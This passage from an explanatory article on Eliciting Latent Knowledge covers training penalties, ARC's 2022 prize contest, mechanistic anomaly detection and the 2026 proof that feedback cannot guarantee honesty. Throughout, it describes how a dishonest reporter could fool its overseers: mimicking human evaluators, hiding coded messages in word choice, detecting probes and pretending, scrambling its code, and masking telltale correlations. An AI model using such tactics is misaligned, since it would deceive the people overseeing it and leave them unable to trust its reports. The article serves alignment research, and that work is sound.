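(loss on the labels) + λ × (penalty),

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. With perfect labels both reporters have zero loss, so the one with the smaller penalty wins, however small λ is. The developers need to find something costly that a human simulator has to do and a direct translator doesn't. A penalty on complexity fails once translation takes more bits than describing a person. Christiano and colleagues tried four others.

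### Computation time

Looking up an answer should be quicker than working through a person's inference, so developers could penalize reporters for the time they take. But a lookup can be slow if the predictor is big enough. Suppose the predictor's net has 10¹³ nodes, and the translator has to read 1% of them, or 100 billion, to answer a question. If a person's inference takes a billion steps, the simulator is about 100 times faster.

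This isn't decisive, because some footage is very hard to explain. The simulator has to explain it from scratch, while the translator can reuse the predictor's work.

The penalty works only if the training questions are hard to answer from the footage, easy for a reporter that can look up what happened, and possible for people to label correctly. It isn't clear that such questions exist. If the video shows an encrypted message, for example, the simulator can't recover the original text in any reasonable time, but the predictor probably can't either, so the translator has nothing to look up. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a cleverly chosen dataset would give the translator a lasting advantage, and they found this approach much more hopeful than the complexity penalty.

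### Results that the predictor computes late

The predictor computes the predicted video last. The simulator needs that video, but the translator needs only what the predictor worked out about the diamond along the way. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter for all the computation used to produce the values it reads. They would have to penalize the reporter's own computation as well, or it could read only the predictor's inputs and redo the rest itself without penalty.

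Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and much later the screen tears in full view. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether anything later in the video will reveal the theft.

Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample in which the predictor can compute what people will believe before it can compute what is true. A robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and leaves no clue. The robber will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Suppose the predictor works through events in order, with the tampering at minute 10 and the theft at minute 40. The translator has to follow events at least to minute 40, but by minute 10 it is already clear that nobody watching will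 believe the diamond is gone. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it can show that either the diamond will be safe or people will believe it is. This reporter answers "yes" at minute 10, even though the diamond will be stolen at minute 40.

Training can produce this reporter if the shortcut ever saves time on a training question without making the answer worse. The shortcut can be even cruder if the loss penalizes only answers that people confidently judge to be wrong. The reporter can then say "yes" once it can show that people won't be confident the diamond is gone.

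The counterexample also gave Christiano and colleagues some hope, because this bad reporter still looks for evidence that the diamond is really safe. It contains something like a translator, with a shortcut added. If people with AI assistants could learn to play the same question-answering game well, they would know which of their methods were shortcuts and could leave those out when they wanted true answers. They would learn through imitative generalization, in which people adopt the best-predicting model as their own. The plan needs penalties that force typical bad reporters to contain a translator, and Christiano and colleagues put the chance of finding them below 50%.

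### Reporters that work with many predictors

A translator is specific to one predictor. To check for a diamond, it might test whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes have the same value. With a predictor whose nodes stood for something else, the translator's answers would be gibberish. The simulator only has to find the video and the actions, so it would give plausible answers with any predictor that stores them in the same place. Developers could therefore add a penalty that grows with the number of predictors a reporter works with.

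Researchers can't directly count the predictors that would get plausible answers from a given reporter, but they can search for one that is simpler than the original. If they find a much simpler one, the reporter didn't depend closely on the original predictor and gets a large penalty.

The penalty makes sense as a way of saving bits. A translator says a lot about the predictor, so anyone who already has the translator needs fewer extra bits to describe the predictor. Suppose a simulator takes 50,000 bits, a translator takes 200,000, and every bit of the translator saves one bit on the predictor. The totals for two predictors of different lengths would be:

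| Length of predictor | Predictor and translator | Predictor and simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 | 1,050,000 |
| 20,000 bits | 200,000 | 70,000 |

The translator's extra length adds nothing to the total penalty with the long predictor. With the short predictor, the translator can save at most 20,000 bits, so the penalty favours the simulator.

A predictor can have a short description and still be enormous when it runs. A simulation of physics, for example, may apply the same few laws to a vast number of atoms. The simulator can then escape the penalty by memorizing what the predictor should look like. Before each answer it makes a random spot check, and it talks nonsense if anything has changed. It now works with only one predictor, and memorizing a short description costs it little. (A real predictor also needs a description of the world's starting conditions, including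 its people, which may be long. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would rescue the penalty, but they didn't consider the question settled.)

### Inconsistent answers

Each of the simulator's answers may look reasonable by itself, so developers could compare answers across scenes. Suppose two scenes have nearly identical actions and footage, and tampering is obvious in only one. If the reporter describes tampering only in that scene, it may be reporting what a person could notice.

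Comparing answers could make cheating much harder, because a bad reporter can't know which other scenes the developers will ask about. It would have to keep its answers consistent across a huge number of possible scenes. Police use the same difficulty when they question two suspects separately. Christiano and colleagues cite a similar result in computer science, where a weak examiner can check far more claims by questioning two provers who can't communicate than by questioning one. They hoped that answering honestly might be the easiest way to stay consistent.

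Their most detailed example involves looking for a strange correlation. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops them. Across a range of plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. Some of the plans have an odd feature, X, such as repeatedly accessing one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt nearby memory and eventually the camera. People can see that a plan has X but don't know that it matters. Given X, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49%, while people still put it at 1%. Both put the chance that the diamond is really safe at 1%, and the example treats tampering and the diamond being safe as independent.

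The diamond looks safe if either event happens. The chance of this, given X, is

- for the predictor, 1 − 0.51 × 0.99 = 49.51%
- for a person, 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%.

The direct translator reports the predictor's own probabilities, so its chance of both events is 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.49%.

The human simulator first gets the footage from the predictor, and the diamond looks safe in 49.51% of cases. It then works out what a person would conclude from the footage. Before seeing it, the person gives tampering a probability of 1%, a safe diamond 1%, and both together 0.01%. If the diamond looks safe, at least one of these must have happened, which had a probability of 1.99%. The person therefore updates to 1/1.99 = 50.25% for tampering, the same for a safe diamond, and 0.01/1.99 = 0.50% for both. If the diamond doesn't look safe, the person concludes that neither happened, so the simulator's overall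 probabilities are these figures multiplied by 49.51%, which gives 24.88% for tampering, 24.88% for a safe diamond and 0.25% for both.

| Given X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering and a safe diamond | 0.49% | 0.25% |
| Tampering only | 48.51% | 24.63% |
| Safe diamond only | 0.51% | 24.63% |
| Neither | 50.49% | 50.49% |

If the two events were independent under the simulator's probabilities, they would have a 24.88% × 24.88% = 6.2% chance of happening together, about 25 times the chance the simulator actually assigns. Its answers therefore imply that tampering and a safe diamond almost never coincide. The translator's answers don't have this negative correlation, so penalising it would favour the translator.

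Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% as the simulator's chance of both events, but this is the person's probability after seeing a safe-looking diamond. It still has to be multiplied by the 50% chance of seeing one, as they do for tampering alone in a footnote (50% × 50% = 25%). The corrected figure of 0.25% makes the correlation slightly stronger, so the argument still holds.

Two more of their footnotes concern the direction of the correlation. Let t and s be the person's probabilities for tampering and a safe diamond, h the person's probability that the diamond will look safe, and q the predictor's. The simulator gives tampering a probability of qt/h, a safe diamond qs/h, and both qts/h. Subtracting the product of the first two from the third gives

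(qts/h²) × (h − q).

This is negative when the predictor predicts a safe-looking diamond more often than people do (q > h), and positive when it does so less often. According to a footnote that makes the same point, developers can find out which case they are in by running the reporter on many random scenes.

According to the other footnote, whenever q is greater than h, the simulator "will always imply a larger negative correlation", whatever the translator says. If this means larger than the translator's, it isn't always true. Suppose the vault has the resources either to stop the robber or to tamper, but not both, and given X the predictor puts each at 25%. On the usual scale from −1 to 1, the translator's correlation is −0.33 and the simulator's is −0.32, so the penalty would slightly favour the simulator.

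A bad reporter could also learn to hide the pattern. It would start with the simulator's answers, look for correlations that might expose it, and adjust its answers to push those correlations the other way. This requires finding where people's expectations are wrong. Running the full predictor many times to find these mistakes would be slow, but a model only twice the size of the human net might reveal the same ones. If the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human net, running the smaller model many times still takes little computation compared with translating. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth. They were much less sure that cheating would always take less computation than honesty.

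### The 2022 prize contest

The Alignment Research Center then offered outsiders prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for training strategies that could handle every counterexample found so far. Entrants had to assume, for instance, that translation could be arbitrarily complex, that undetectable tampering might have nothing in common with detectable tampering, and that later actions might never reveal it. The Center reported receiving 197 proposals in January and February 2022. It awarded 32 prizes of up to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The quality of the entries surprised the judges, though most entries explored approaches that the Center had already considered.

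One group of proposals rewarded reporters for varied answers, because the simulator can't vary its answers when the footage is the same. But a reporter can vary its answers without making them more accurate. Suppose 100 scenes have identical footage, a thief has taken the diamond in 30 of them, and a person would put the chance of theft at 30%. A reporter could use the predictor's internal state to generate random numbers, and use those to pick 30 scenes in which to say "stolen". Its answers would vary as much as the translator's, but on average only nine of the 30 scenes would be real thefts. This is only slightly harder than ordinary simulation, so these proposals received only honourable mentions.

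The largest group of prizewinners proposed rewarding answers that help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. Random-looking answers would be much less useful for this. The reporter could still cheat by hiding a code in its choice of words. Developers could block this by allowing only a few possible answers and checking them for consistency, but the reporter could then put the code in its answers to questions that people can't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon or whether a thief has tampered with the camera. The question about the camera is the one the owner most wants answered truthfully.

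Sam Marks won a prize for proposing to penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's state changes only a little. In his example, a thief raises a fake screen in front of the camera in one second, then tries again in half a second, then a quarter, and so on, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, and the translator describes them in almost the same way, but the simulator reports a theft on the ninth and a safe diamond on the tenth. However, a small change in the predictor's state can represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, for example, inserting the word "not" can reverse what a belief means.

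Three prizes went to proposals for training a series of reporters alongside gradually better predictors. The first predictor would be so simple that translation would be the easiest way to answer, and each later reporter would need only a small update. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system made honest early in training will stay honest. The Center replied that a predictor may at some point develop a new way of making forecasts. For example, it might start by simulating cells and later also reason about whole objects. Translating the new method could require a lot of extra complexity all at once, and adding a human simulator for that part might be easier. The reporter would then be honest about some of what the predictor knows and simulate people for the rest.

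The Center had similar replies to other proposals:

| Proposal | How a bad reporter or predictor could get around it |
|---|---|
| Penalize a reporter if another model can easily adapt it to predict what people will say | The reporter simulates people with code so scrambled that nobody can adapt it |
| Compress the predictor's state until nobody can reconstruct the footage from it | The compressor simulates a person and keeps only that person's conclusions |
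| Alter the predictor's state to change one answer, then check that related answers change sensibly | The reporter detects the alteration and treats it as an instruction about what to pretend |
| Let the predictor hand some of its work to a model of human reasoning, so that it gains by describing the scene accurately | The predictor describes an imaginary computer running whatever calculation it needs |

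Most of these replies assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, which may not be true of a real network. The Center considered some of the assumptions behind the harder counterexamples substantially more pessimistic than those it started with.

### Looking for the normal reason

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room at minute 10 to still be there at minute 11. The translator's answers fit this expectation because the predictor itself represents objects as staying where they are, while the simulator's answers fit it because the simulator searches for a story that a person would find consistent. If developers could trace these reasons, they could prefer the reporter whose consistency comes from the predictor.

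By the end of 2022 the Alignment Research Center was working almost entirely on a version of this idea that didn't need a reporter. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the approach. Developers collect scenes in which the diamond appears on camera and really is there. They explain, in terms of the predictor's internal workings, why it forecasts a diamond in those scenes. For a new plan, they ask whether the predictor forecasts a diamond for the same reason.

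The normal reason the camera keeps showing a diamond might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms and reaches the camera. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the robber chose a good fake. Even an atom-for-atom copy would be there because someone put it there. It may be impossible to steal the diamond and have the camera keep showing one for the normal reason.

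In practice the diamond may appear safe for several reasons, and the developers may not know which are bad. They choose a small number ε that is larger than the share of training scenes with a bad reason. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training scenes might then be the complete set of good ones. If even one such set fails to explain a new scene, they treat the scene as suspicious.

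Suppose the diamond appears safe in training because nobody tries to steal it in 95% of scenes, the vault stops a thief in 4.99%, and tampering goes undetected in 0.01%. The developers choose an ε of 0.1%, so a set of reasons must explain at least 99.9% of the scenes to qualify. The first two reasons together explain 99.99%, so a new scene that depends on tampering is suspicious. A set that leaves out the vault's defences explains at most 95.01%. Every qualifying set therefore includes the defences, and a plan that uses them to stop a thief passes.

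Suppose the training scenes contain so few thieves that the vault's defences explain only 0.05% of the scenes. A set without the defences explains 99.95% and qualifies, so the method flags an honest defence just as it flags tampering. This is a serious problem for the SmartVault because its owner wants it to defend the diamond in new ways.

A second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, might help. When the diamond is there, its presence explains both the picture and the reading on the plate, whether nobody came or the vault stopped a thief. A thief who takes the diamond has to fake both. The developers could therefore look for the nearest common cause of the two readings in training, and check whether that cause still explains why the readings agree later. The Center set this idea aside until it had a better definition of an explanation.

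### From explanations to estimates

The Center has tried to base that definition on heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by reasoning from plausible assumptions without proving them. On the podcast AXRP (2023), Xu discussed the hope that a formal theory of such arguments would let researchers define a "mechanistic anomaly" mathematically.

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, gives the example of estimating what fraction of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. You could check 1,000 of them at random, find that 520 do, and estimate 52%, assuming that the unchecked numbers are like the checked ones. A heuristic argument could instead start by assuming that even and odd are equally likely and that each number's result is independent of the others. The 1,000 checks would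 then raise the estimate only from 50% to about 50.000002%.

The Center calls the second kind of estimate mechanistic, and it wants to make such estimates for neural networks. A reporter that has answered 1,000 test questions honestly may behave differently on questions about hidden tampering. A mechanistic estimate would predict the reporter's behaviour from how it works, without assuming that the untested answers resemble the tested ones.

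In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) studied language models that had learned to behave differently in certain contexts. They trained detectors on the models' internal activity to flag cases that differed substantially from the training environment. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked on every model and task. The researchers concluded that such methods might be useful where the stakes are low but need to improve before being used where the stakes are high.

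Some of the Center's own researchers have had doubts, including David Matolcsi, who worked there for a little over a year and explained his scepticism in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, part of the same series, he writes that the Center chose two tasks, anomaly detection and estimating the probability of very rare outputs, to clarify what counts as a good enough explanation.

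By 2026 the Alignment Research Center had turned to a more basic problem. It says it is working on understanding neural networks' outputs better than random sampling can. *Heuristic explanations*, a survey entry on this research, estimates that between one and ten people work on it full-time. The research has had some success. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. The method starts with statistics that describe the inputs, such as their average and spread, and calculates how each layer changes them. For wide networks with random weights, it estimates the average output more efficiently than running the network on random inputs.

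Those networks haven't learned anything, though, so they have no knowledge to hide. The next step is to find the structure that training adds and use it to improve the estimates. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the Center doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of this step. The scrambled simulator from the prize contest is a problem here too. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a program so thoroughly that its code revealed nothing beyond what the program does. If training could scramble a network this way, nobody could explain it by studying the finished weights. The Center therefore plans to watch the network during training and record new structure as it forms.

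Anomaly detection is now an optional part of the plan and "mostly on the back burner". According to the same account, nobody has managed to state the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture. The writer couldn't explain how it would work and suspected that nobody else at the Center could either, though many colleagues still think it is possible.

In August 2026 Christiano came back to lead the Center. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) describes two bets behind the Center's work. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, and he gives this less than even odds. He gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He still believes explanations could help developers define a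 loss in terms of what causes the footage to look normal. But the Center has spent little time on this recently, because finding any explanations at all will probably be the main difficulty.

### Heeding a single alarm

Developers who had to deploy a powerful AI sooner could still use several imperfect penalties at once. Christiano and colleagues advised training many different reporters and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. The reporters should differ in their penalties, training data and architecture. Some should learn from a small number of very carefully made labels, and others from scenes designed to be as hard as possible for a simulator. They particularly recommended trying the penalty on late-computed results, and a combination of the penalties on complexity, time and working with many predictors.

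They would take a single alarm seriously even if every other reporter disagreed. A reporter that does well in training and then goes wrong has most likely learned something like human simulation, and a simulator doesn't report tampering that people can't see. An alarm that no person would have raised is therefore more likely to come from a translator.

Some contest entrants suggested the opposite: keeping only reporters that agree with one another. The Alignment Research Center objected that this helps only if the group already includes translators, and that the rule may favour simulators over translators. Suppose 19 of 20 reporters are simulators and one is a translator, and they judge 100 plans, of which 90 are sound and ten involve hidden tampering. A majority vote approves all 100, but a rule that rejects a plan after a single alarm rejects all ten tampered plans.

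False alarms make this rule reject more sound plans. If each of the 20 reporters wrongly reports tampering in 1% of sound plans, and their mistakes are independent, about 18% of sound plans will draw at least one objection. The owner would lose about 16 of the 90 sound plans but still have plenty to choose from. A reporter that learned to raise alarms whether or not there was tampering would do more damage, so Christiano and colleagues warned against rewarding reporters for frightening answers or just for being different.

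With this rule, developers can try a penalty without worrying that it might favour the simulator, because adding another simulator doesn't override the other reporters. But at least one reporter still has to detect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues thought the combined approach might plausibly work when the main difficulty was translating between the AI's concepts and human ones. They expected it would almost certainly fail for large models that run search or learning processes internally.

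## The 2026 proof that feedback on answers cannot guarantee honesty

Christiano and colleagues rejected training strategies by describing worlds in which those strategies could fail. In June 2026 Friedl and colleagues gave a proof instead. They defined honesty, the evaluator and the training process mathematically, and showed that a class of strategies can't guarantee an honest AI, even if every label in training is correct. The proof is short. The definitions are the harder part, and how much the result means depends on them.

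### A diagram of the training situation

Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets that include an agent's choices and rewards. Chance nodes stand for things the agent doesn't choose, decision nodes for its choices, and utility nodes for its reward. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent can see that variable when it decides. The diagram gives probabilities for everything except the decisions. A policy sets the probability of each decision, given what the agent sees, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected reward.

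One of their examples is an AI that reports the weather. In a simplified version with invented details, a chance node for sunshine has an arrow to a chance node for a light sensor's reading. The reading and the developers' question both have arrows to the decision node, which is the AI's answer, and the answer has an arrow to the utility node. If the developers can look out of a window, they can make the reward depend on sunshine as well as the answer, and reward "sunny" exactly when it is sunny. In a windowless room, sunshine is latent for them, so they can reward the AI only on the basis of things they observe, such as its answer and a newspaper forecast.

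A training strategy consists of a reward built only from variables the developers can observe, a procedure for collecting data, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent and the data into a trained agent. A strategy solves ELK if the trained agent is capable and answers honestly, including about latent variables.

### Truthful answers and honest answers

Friedl and colleagues use one diagram for the real world and another for the agent's beliefs about it. If the question is about a variable Y, the answer y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if the agent considers no other value more probable:

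Pᴬ(Y = y | o) ≥ Pᴬ(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ.

Pᴬ stands for the agent's own probabilities and o for everything it observes when it answers. An agent counts as honest only if all its answers are honest in every situation the diagram allows.

Two football referees illustrate the difference. The first has linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and he makes the wrong call when he believes their mistaken report that a player is offside. The second has linesmen who are never wrong, but he thinks someone has bribed them, so he ignores their correct report that a player is onside and disallows a good goal. Both referees are honest, but neither call is truthful. The first lacked information, while the second had all he needed but misunderstood how his linesmen worked.

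Under this definition, an honest answer is the agent's best guess. An AI that assigns a 60% probability to sunshine, 20% to rain and 20% to fog honestly answers that the sun is shining, without expressing doubt. This could be a problem for the owner of the SmartVault, because an AI that assigns a 51% probability to the diamond being safe would honestly answer "yes" when asked whether it is safe.

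Some of the same researchers later argued in *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) that honesty requires more than reporting one's beliefs. They define an honest act as one that gives the other person objective reasons to trust the speaker to cooperate. They borrow the example of Mary, whose new boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She answers that he has been ill for two weeks. This is true and she believes it, but she had a date with her ex the night before. An agent in Friedl and colleagues' diagrams can't mislead anyone this way, because it has to answer by naming a value of the variable in the question. A chatbot asked whether the diamond is safe could, for example, reply that the camera shows it clearly.

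For a sufficiently capable agent with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Having enough information means that the agent's observations settle the question, so that one value has a real probability of 1. The first referee never meets this condition, however good his judgment, because his linesmen are sometimes wrong.

The measure of capability is regret, the expected reward an agent gives up compared with an optimal policy. Richens and Everitt, who also worked on the 2026 proof, showed in 2024 that an agent with low regret under a wide range of changes to its environment must have a nearly correct causal model of it. If the agent's regret is at most δ, its probabilities are off by at most kδ, where k is a constant that depends on the diagram. Suppose k is 20 and δ is 0.02. The probabilities are then off by at most 0.4. The true answer has a real probability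 of 1, so the agent gives it at least 0.6. Every false answer gets at most 0.4, so the agent's best guess is true.

Rewarding true answers also encourages honesty when the agent lacks information. If a video review pays the first referee for every correct call, his best policy is to follow his linesmen, even though they will sometimes mislead him. But this depends on the reviewer seeing what happened, and in ELK the reviewer can't always do that.

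### Mistakes that the AI can learn

Friedl and colleagues add the evaluator to the diagram as its own node. The evaluator makes a best guess about Y from what it observes, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for matching that guess and 0 otherwise. An evaluation simulator is an agent that always answers with the evaluator's best guess. A human simulator is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a person. If automated tests evaluate code, for example, the evaluation simulator says "correct" about any program that would pass the tests, even if a human programmer would disagree.

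The learnable-mistakes theorem shows that if the evaluator makes any learnable mistakes in training, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent can see, the evaluator's most likely answer differs from the answer most likely to be true.

Suppose the engineer who labels programs as correct or incorrect sometimes overlooks a fault that makes programs crash when a counter gets too large. If she misses it at random 30% of the time, the agent can't predict which of her labels will be wrong, so it still does best to answer "incorrect" for every program with the fault, which matches her label in 70% of cases. If she misses it 60% of the time, the best answer becomes "correct". Even at 30%, the best answer can become "correct" for some programs if the agent can tell where she will miss the fault, for instance because she nearly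 always misses it in programs longer than 500 lines.

The proof follows from the reward. Wherever the evaluator's most likely answer is false, an optimal policy gives that answer. A robustly capable agent is by definition optimal throughout training, so it gives the false answer too. This is dishonest because the agent's model of the world is good enough for it to know the answer is false.

The proof requires the agent to be exactly optimal, so it doesn't show that one bad batch of labels would turn any capable AI into a simulator. An honest agent that gives up a tiny reward on one question in a billion doesn't count as robustly capable. In the bit-counting arguments, by contrast, a bias towards honesty could outweigh a few mistaken labels. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the theorem doesn't apply to the agents it produces.

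The proof also uses only the agent's behaviour in training. An agent could learn to say "correct" about long programs with the counter fault and be honest about everything else. It would be optimal in training, and it would count as dishonest because one dishonest answer is enough. But outside training it would still report all the other faults that the engineer would miss. Friedl and colleagues prove that the agent copies the evaluator's learnable mistakes in training. They describe the theorem as guaranteeing that the agent generalizes badly, but it leaves open whether the agent copies the evaluator everywhere else.

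Developers might also accept that the AI will simulate an evaluator and try to choose which evaluator it simulates. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* reports a small experiment of this kind, in which a language model had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and between 0.5 and 1.5 for agreeing, depending on how easily the evaluator could be swayed. For some models, each training prompt described how easily the evaluator could be swayed. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator who couldn't be swayed at all, which the models had never seen in training. Models trained with the descriptions wrongly agreed 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for models trained without them.

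A model that has learned to satisfy whichever evaluator the prompt describes is still a simulator, but a harmless one if the prompt describes someone who is always right. But the method was unreliable. Of nine models whose training differed only in random seed, six learned to follow the descriptions and three stayed sycophantic.

### Perfect labels in training

The perfect-feedback theorem is the impossibility result in the paper's title. It covers the case where the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

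Friedl and colleagues derive this from a more general problem called goal misgeneralization. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it does well in training and remains capable in new situations, but pursues a different goal there. This differs from losing the ability to perform when conditions change.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studied the problem in simple games such as "Cheese in the Corner". In some levels, the intended goal and a "proxy" goal called for the same behaviour, and agents did well in these with almost every training method and mix of levels. In levels where the two goals conflicted, agents that did worse at the intended goal tended to do better at the proxy, which training had never rewarded.

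To prove the general result, Friedl and colleagues consider an intended reward and a wrong reward that have the same optimal policies throughout training. They assume that in some new situation, every policy that is optimal for the wrong reward does very badly by the intended one. An agent that is optimal for the wrong reward everywhere is also optimal for the intended reward in training, so a strategy that may output any capable agent may output this one. The agent would then do very badly by the intended reward in the new situation.

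For ELK, the intended reward favors the answer most likely to be true, and the wrong reward favors the answer that matches the evaluator's. The two rewards have the same optimal policies as long as the evaluator is always right. For example, if the engineer labels every training program correctly, the rewards conflict only on later programs with faults she would miss.

So far this is the informal argument about equal loss in mathematical form. The theorem adds the condition that the strategy be indifferent. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either of them. Here "may" means only that the developers can't rule either agent out. The theorem therefore assumes that any robustly capable agent might come out of training, and the proof shows that the evaluation simulator is one of these agents.

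The result is about what developers can be sure of. A training method that produced an honest agent every time would still count as indifferent until somebody had good reason to believe that it did. The theorem also applies equally to a method that produces simulators half the time and one that does so once in a trillion runs. Optimists and pessimists about what gradient descent tends to find could both accept the theorem, so it can't settle their disagreement.

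The learnable-mistakes theorem has a much stronger conclusion because it covers every robustly capable agent, but developers can avoid its main condition by removing the mistakes from their labels. Honesty then becomes possible, whereas under the theorem's conditions the agent is certain to be dishonest on at least some training questions. However, better labels alone can't guarantee honesty.

### Strategies that the proof does not cover

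The paper's abstract describes the result as covering every feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour. The theorem is narrower, because such a strategy needn't be indifferent. Two training methods can give the same feedback on the same answers and still tend to produce different agents. If developers could show that gradient descent favours the direct translator, for instance because looking up an answer takes less computation than simulating a person, the theorem would not apply to them.

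The game experiments give some reason to think that training methods can differ in this way, since both the method and the mix of levels affected whether agents learned the intended goal. But the researchers could include levels where the two goals conflicted and reward the right behaviour there. The equivalent in ELK would be scenes that fool the evaluator, which nobody can label.

Penalties on internal computation also fall outside the theorem, because they can assign different losses to two agents that give the same answers. Developers would still have to show that the penalty favours the honest agent. The counterexamples to penalties on complexity and computation time address this requirement, and the theorem does not affect their strength.

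Developers might also base feedback on the model's internals. The proof assumes that the people training the agent can't read its beliefs. If they could, they could reward each answer for matching what the agent believes, even if they couldn't check the diamond themselves. Friedl and colleagues list this as a direction for future work. The readings would have to stay accurate in situations where the evaluator goes wrong, so developers couldn't validate them only on easy scenes.

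A simpler way to avoid the problem is to ask the AI only the kinds of questions it was trained on. An evaluation simulator answers these correctly, because the evaluator does. For the SmartVault, this would mean giving up every plan that people can't follow, and those plans are most of the reason for having such a capable AI.

Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to systems that aren't agents, such as Scientist AI. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues, including Ward, published a plan for that system. The plan doesn't cite the proof, but it contains a possible way around it. Scientist AI is trained to match a single set of probabilities, fixed by the data and the probabilities it starts from, rather than to win an evaluator's approval. Bengio and colleagues require that no other set achieve the minimum loss. If they can build such a system and train it to that minimum,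 an honest predictor and a simulator would no longer tie for the lowest loss.

The difficulty is then what the system takes "the diamond is safe" to mean. Bengio and colleagues add a check on the system's reasoning, which it must spell out as statements in ordinary language. The system assigns a probability to each statement, and training penalizes it if these are inconsistent with the conclusion. They concede that beliefs the system can't put into words could escape this check.

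Nejati-Mehr and colleagues, who also don't cite the proof, raise a different objection to Scientist AI. They argue that only something people could appropriately treat as a person can be honest or dishonest, because honesty depends on trust and people merely rely on tools. A system designed to have no agency would then be neither. The objection is largely about the word "honest", since a predictor can report or fail to report its best guess whether or not we call that honesty. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues themselves suggest that Bengio's safety argument should be framed in terms of reliability instead.

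### What the proof assumes

The real diagram and the agent's diagram contain the same variables, and every question clearly refers to one of them, which excludes ontology mismatch. If an AI thinks only in terms of fields and has no variable for the diamond, the definition of honesty doesn't apply until somebody supplies a translation. A capable agent's honest answers would also no longer be guaranteed to be true, because a perfect model of the fields needn't contain any belief about diamonds. The perfect-feedback theorem would probably still hold in some form, because the evaluator's answers would still be in human terms, so an agent could still learn to predict them, and the honest alternative would only become harder to specify.

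The evaluator's best guesses also come from the correct model of the world, so it makes mistakes only when it lacks information. Friedl and colleagues call this assumption overly optimistic. An engineer who misunderstands how computer memory works will mislabel even some simple programs, in a consistent way that an AI can learn. Perfect labels would therefore be harder to get from realistic evaluators, and the learnable-mistakes theorem would apply more often.

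The 2024 result about causal models adds a further assumption, that the agent's decisions affect nothing except its own reward. The SmartVault violates this assumption, because the owner cancels a plan when the reporter answers "no", so the answer affects what happens to the diamond. Later work has partly extended the 2024 result to such cases. The result also requires the agent to do well under many changes to its environment, not just in training. An agent that has mastered only its training data might have a faulty model of the world, so some of its false answers could be honest mistakes. Both points weaken the learnable-mistakes theorem, which requires the agent to know the right answer. They don't affect the perfect-feedback theorem, which requires only that one possible agent matches the evaluator everywhere.

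Finally, the proof covers only questions about the value of a variable, which the agent answers with its best guess. Friedl and colleagues note that honesty would need another definition if people asked for probabilities instead. The owner of the vault would have good reason to ask for them, since the owner should not approve a plan with only a 51% chance of success. But an evaluation simulator could adapt just as easily by reporting the probability the evaluator would give.

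## What models trained on limited or mistaken labels have learned

The 2026 proof doesn't establish how often training produces a simulator, and only experiments can show that. Christiano designed one such experiment in 2021, the French test, which kept questions about tone out of the training.

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano also suggested supervising answers about German and Spanish and testing French, or supervising sentences up to an eighth-grade reading level and testing college-level ones. The held-out subject might simply be harder, so he would compare the model with a second one whose training had included that subject. Models usually generalize better from a thousand categories, but he wanted only three to five because developers will have to rely on a few large jumps in difficulty. People can answer some questions quickly, some with careful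 thought, some only after a very thorough check, and some never.

His biggest concern was that people often write honest explanations of French sentences and rarely write convincing nonsense about them. A model that has read the explanations may answer honestly because honest answers are familiar. He proposed repeating the test with a model that had no explanations to copy, such as one that plays the video game StarCraft and has never read about it. Most later experiments used language models and questions that people had already answered, so his concern applies to those experiments too.

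### Correct labels on easy questions

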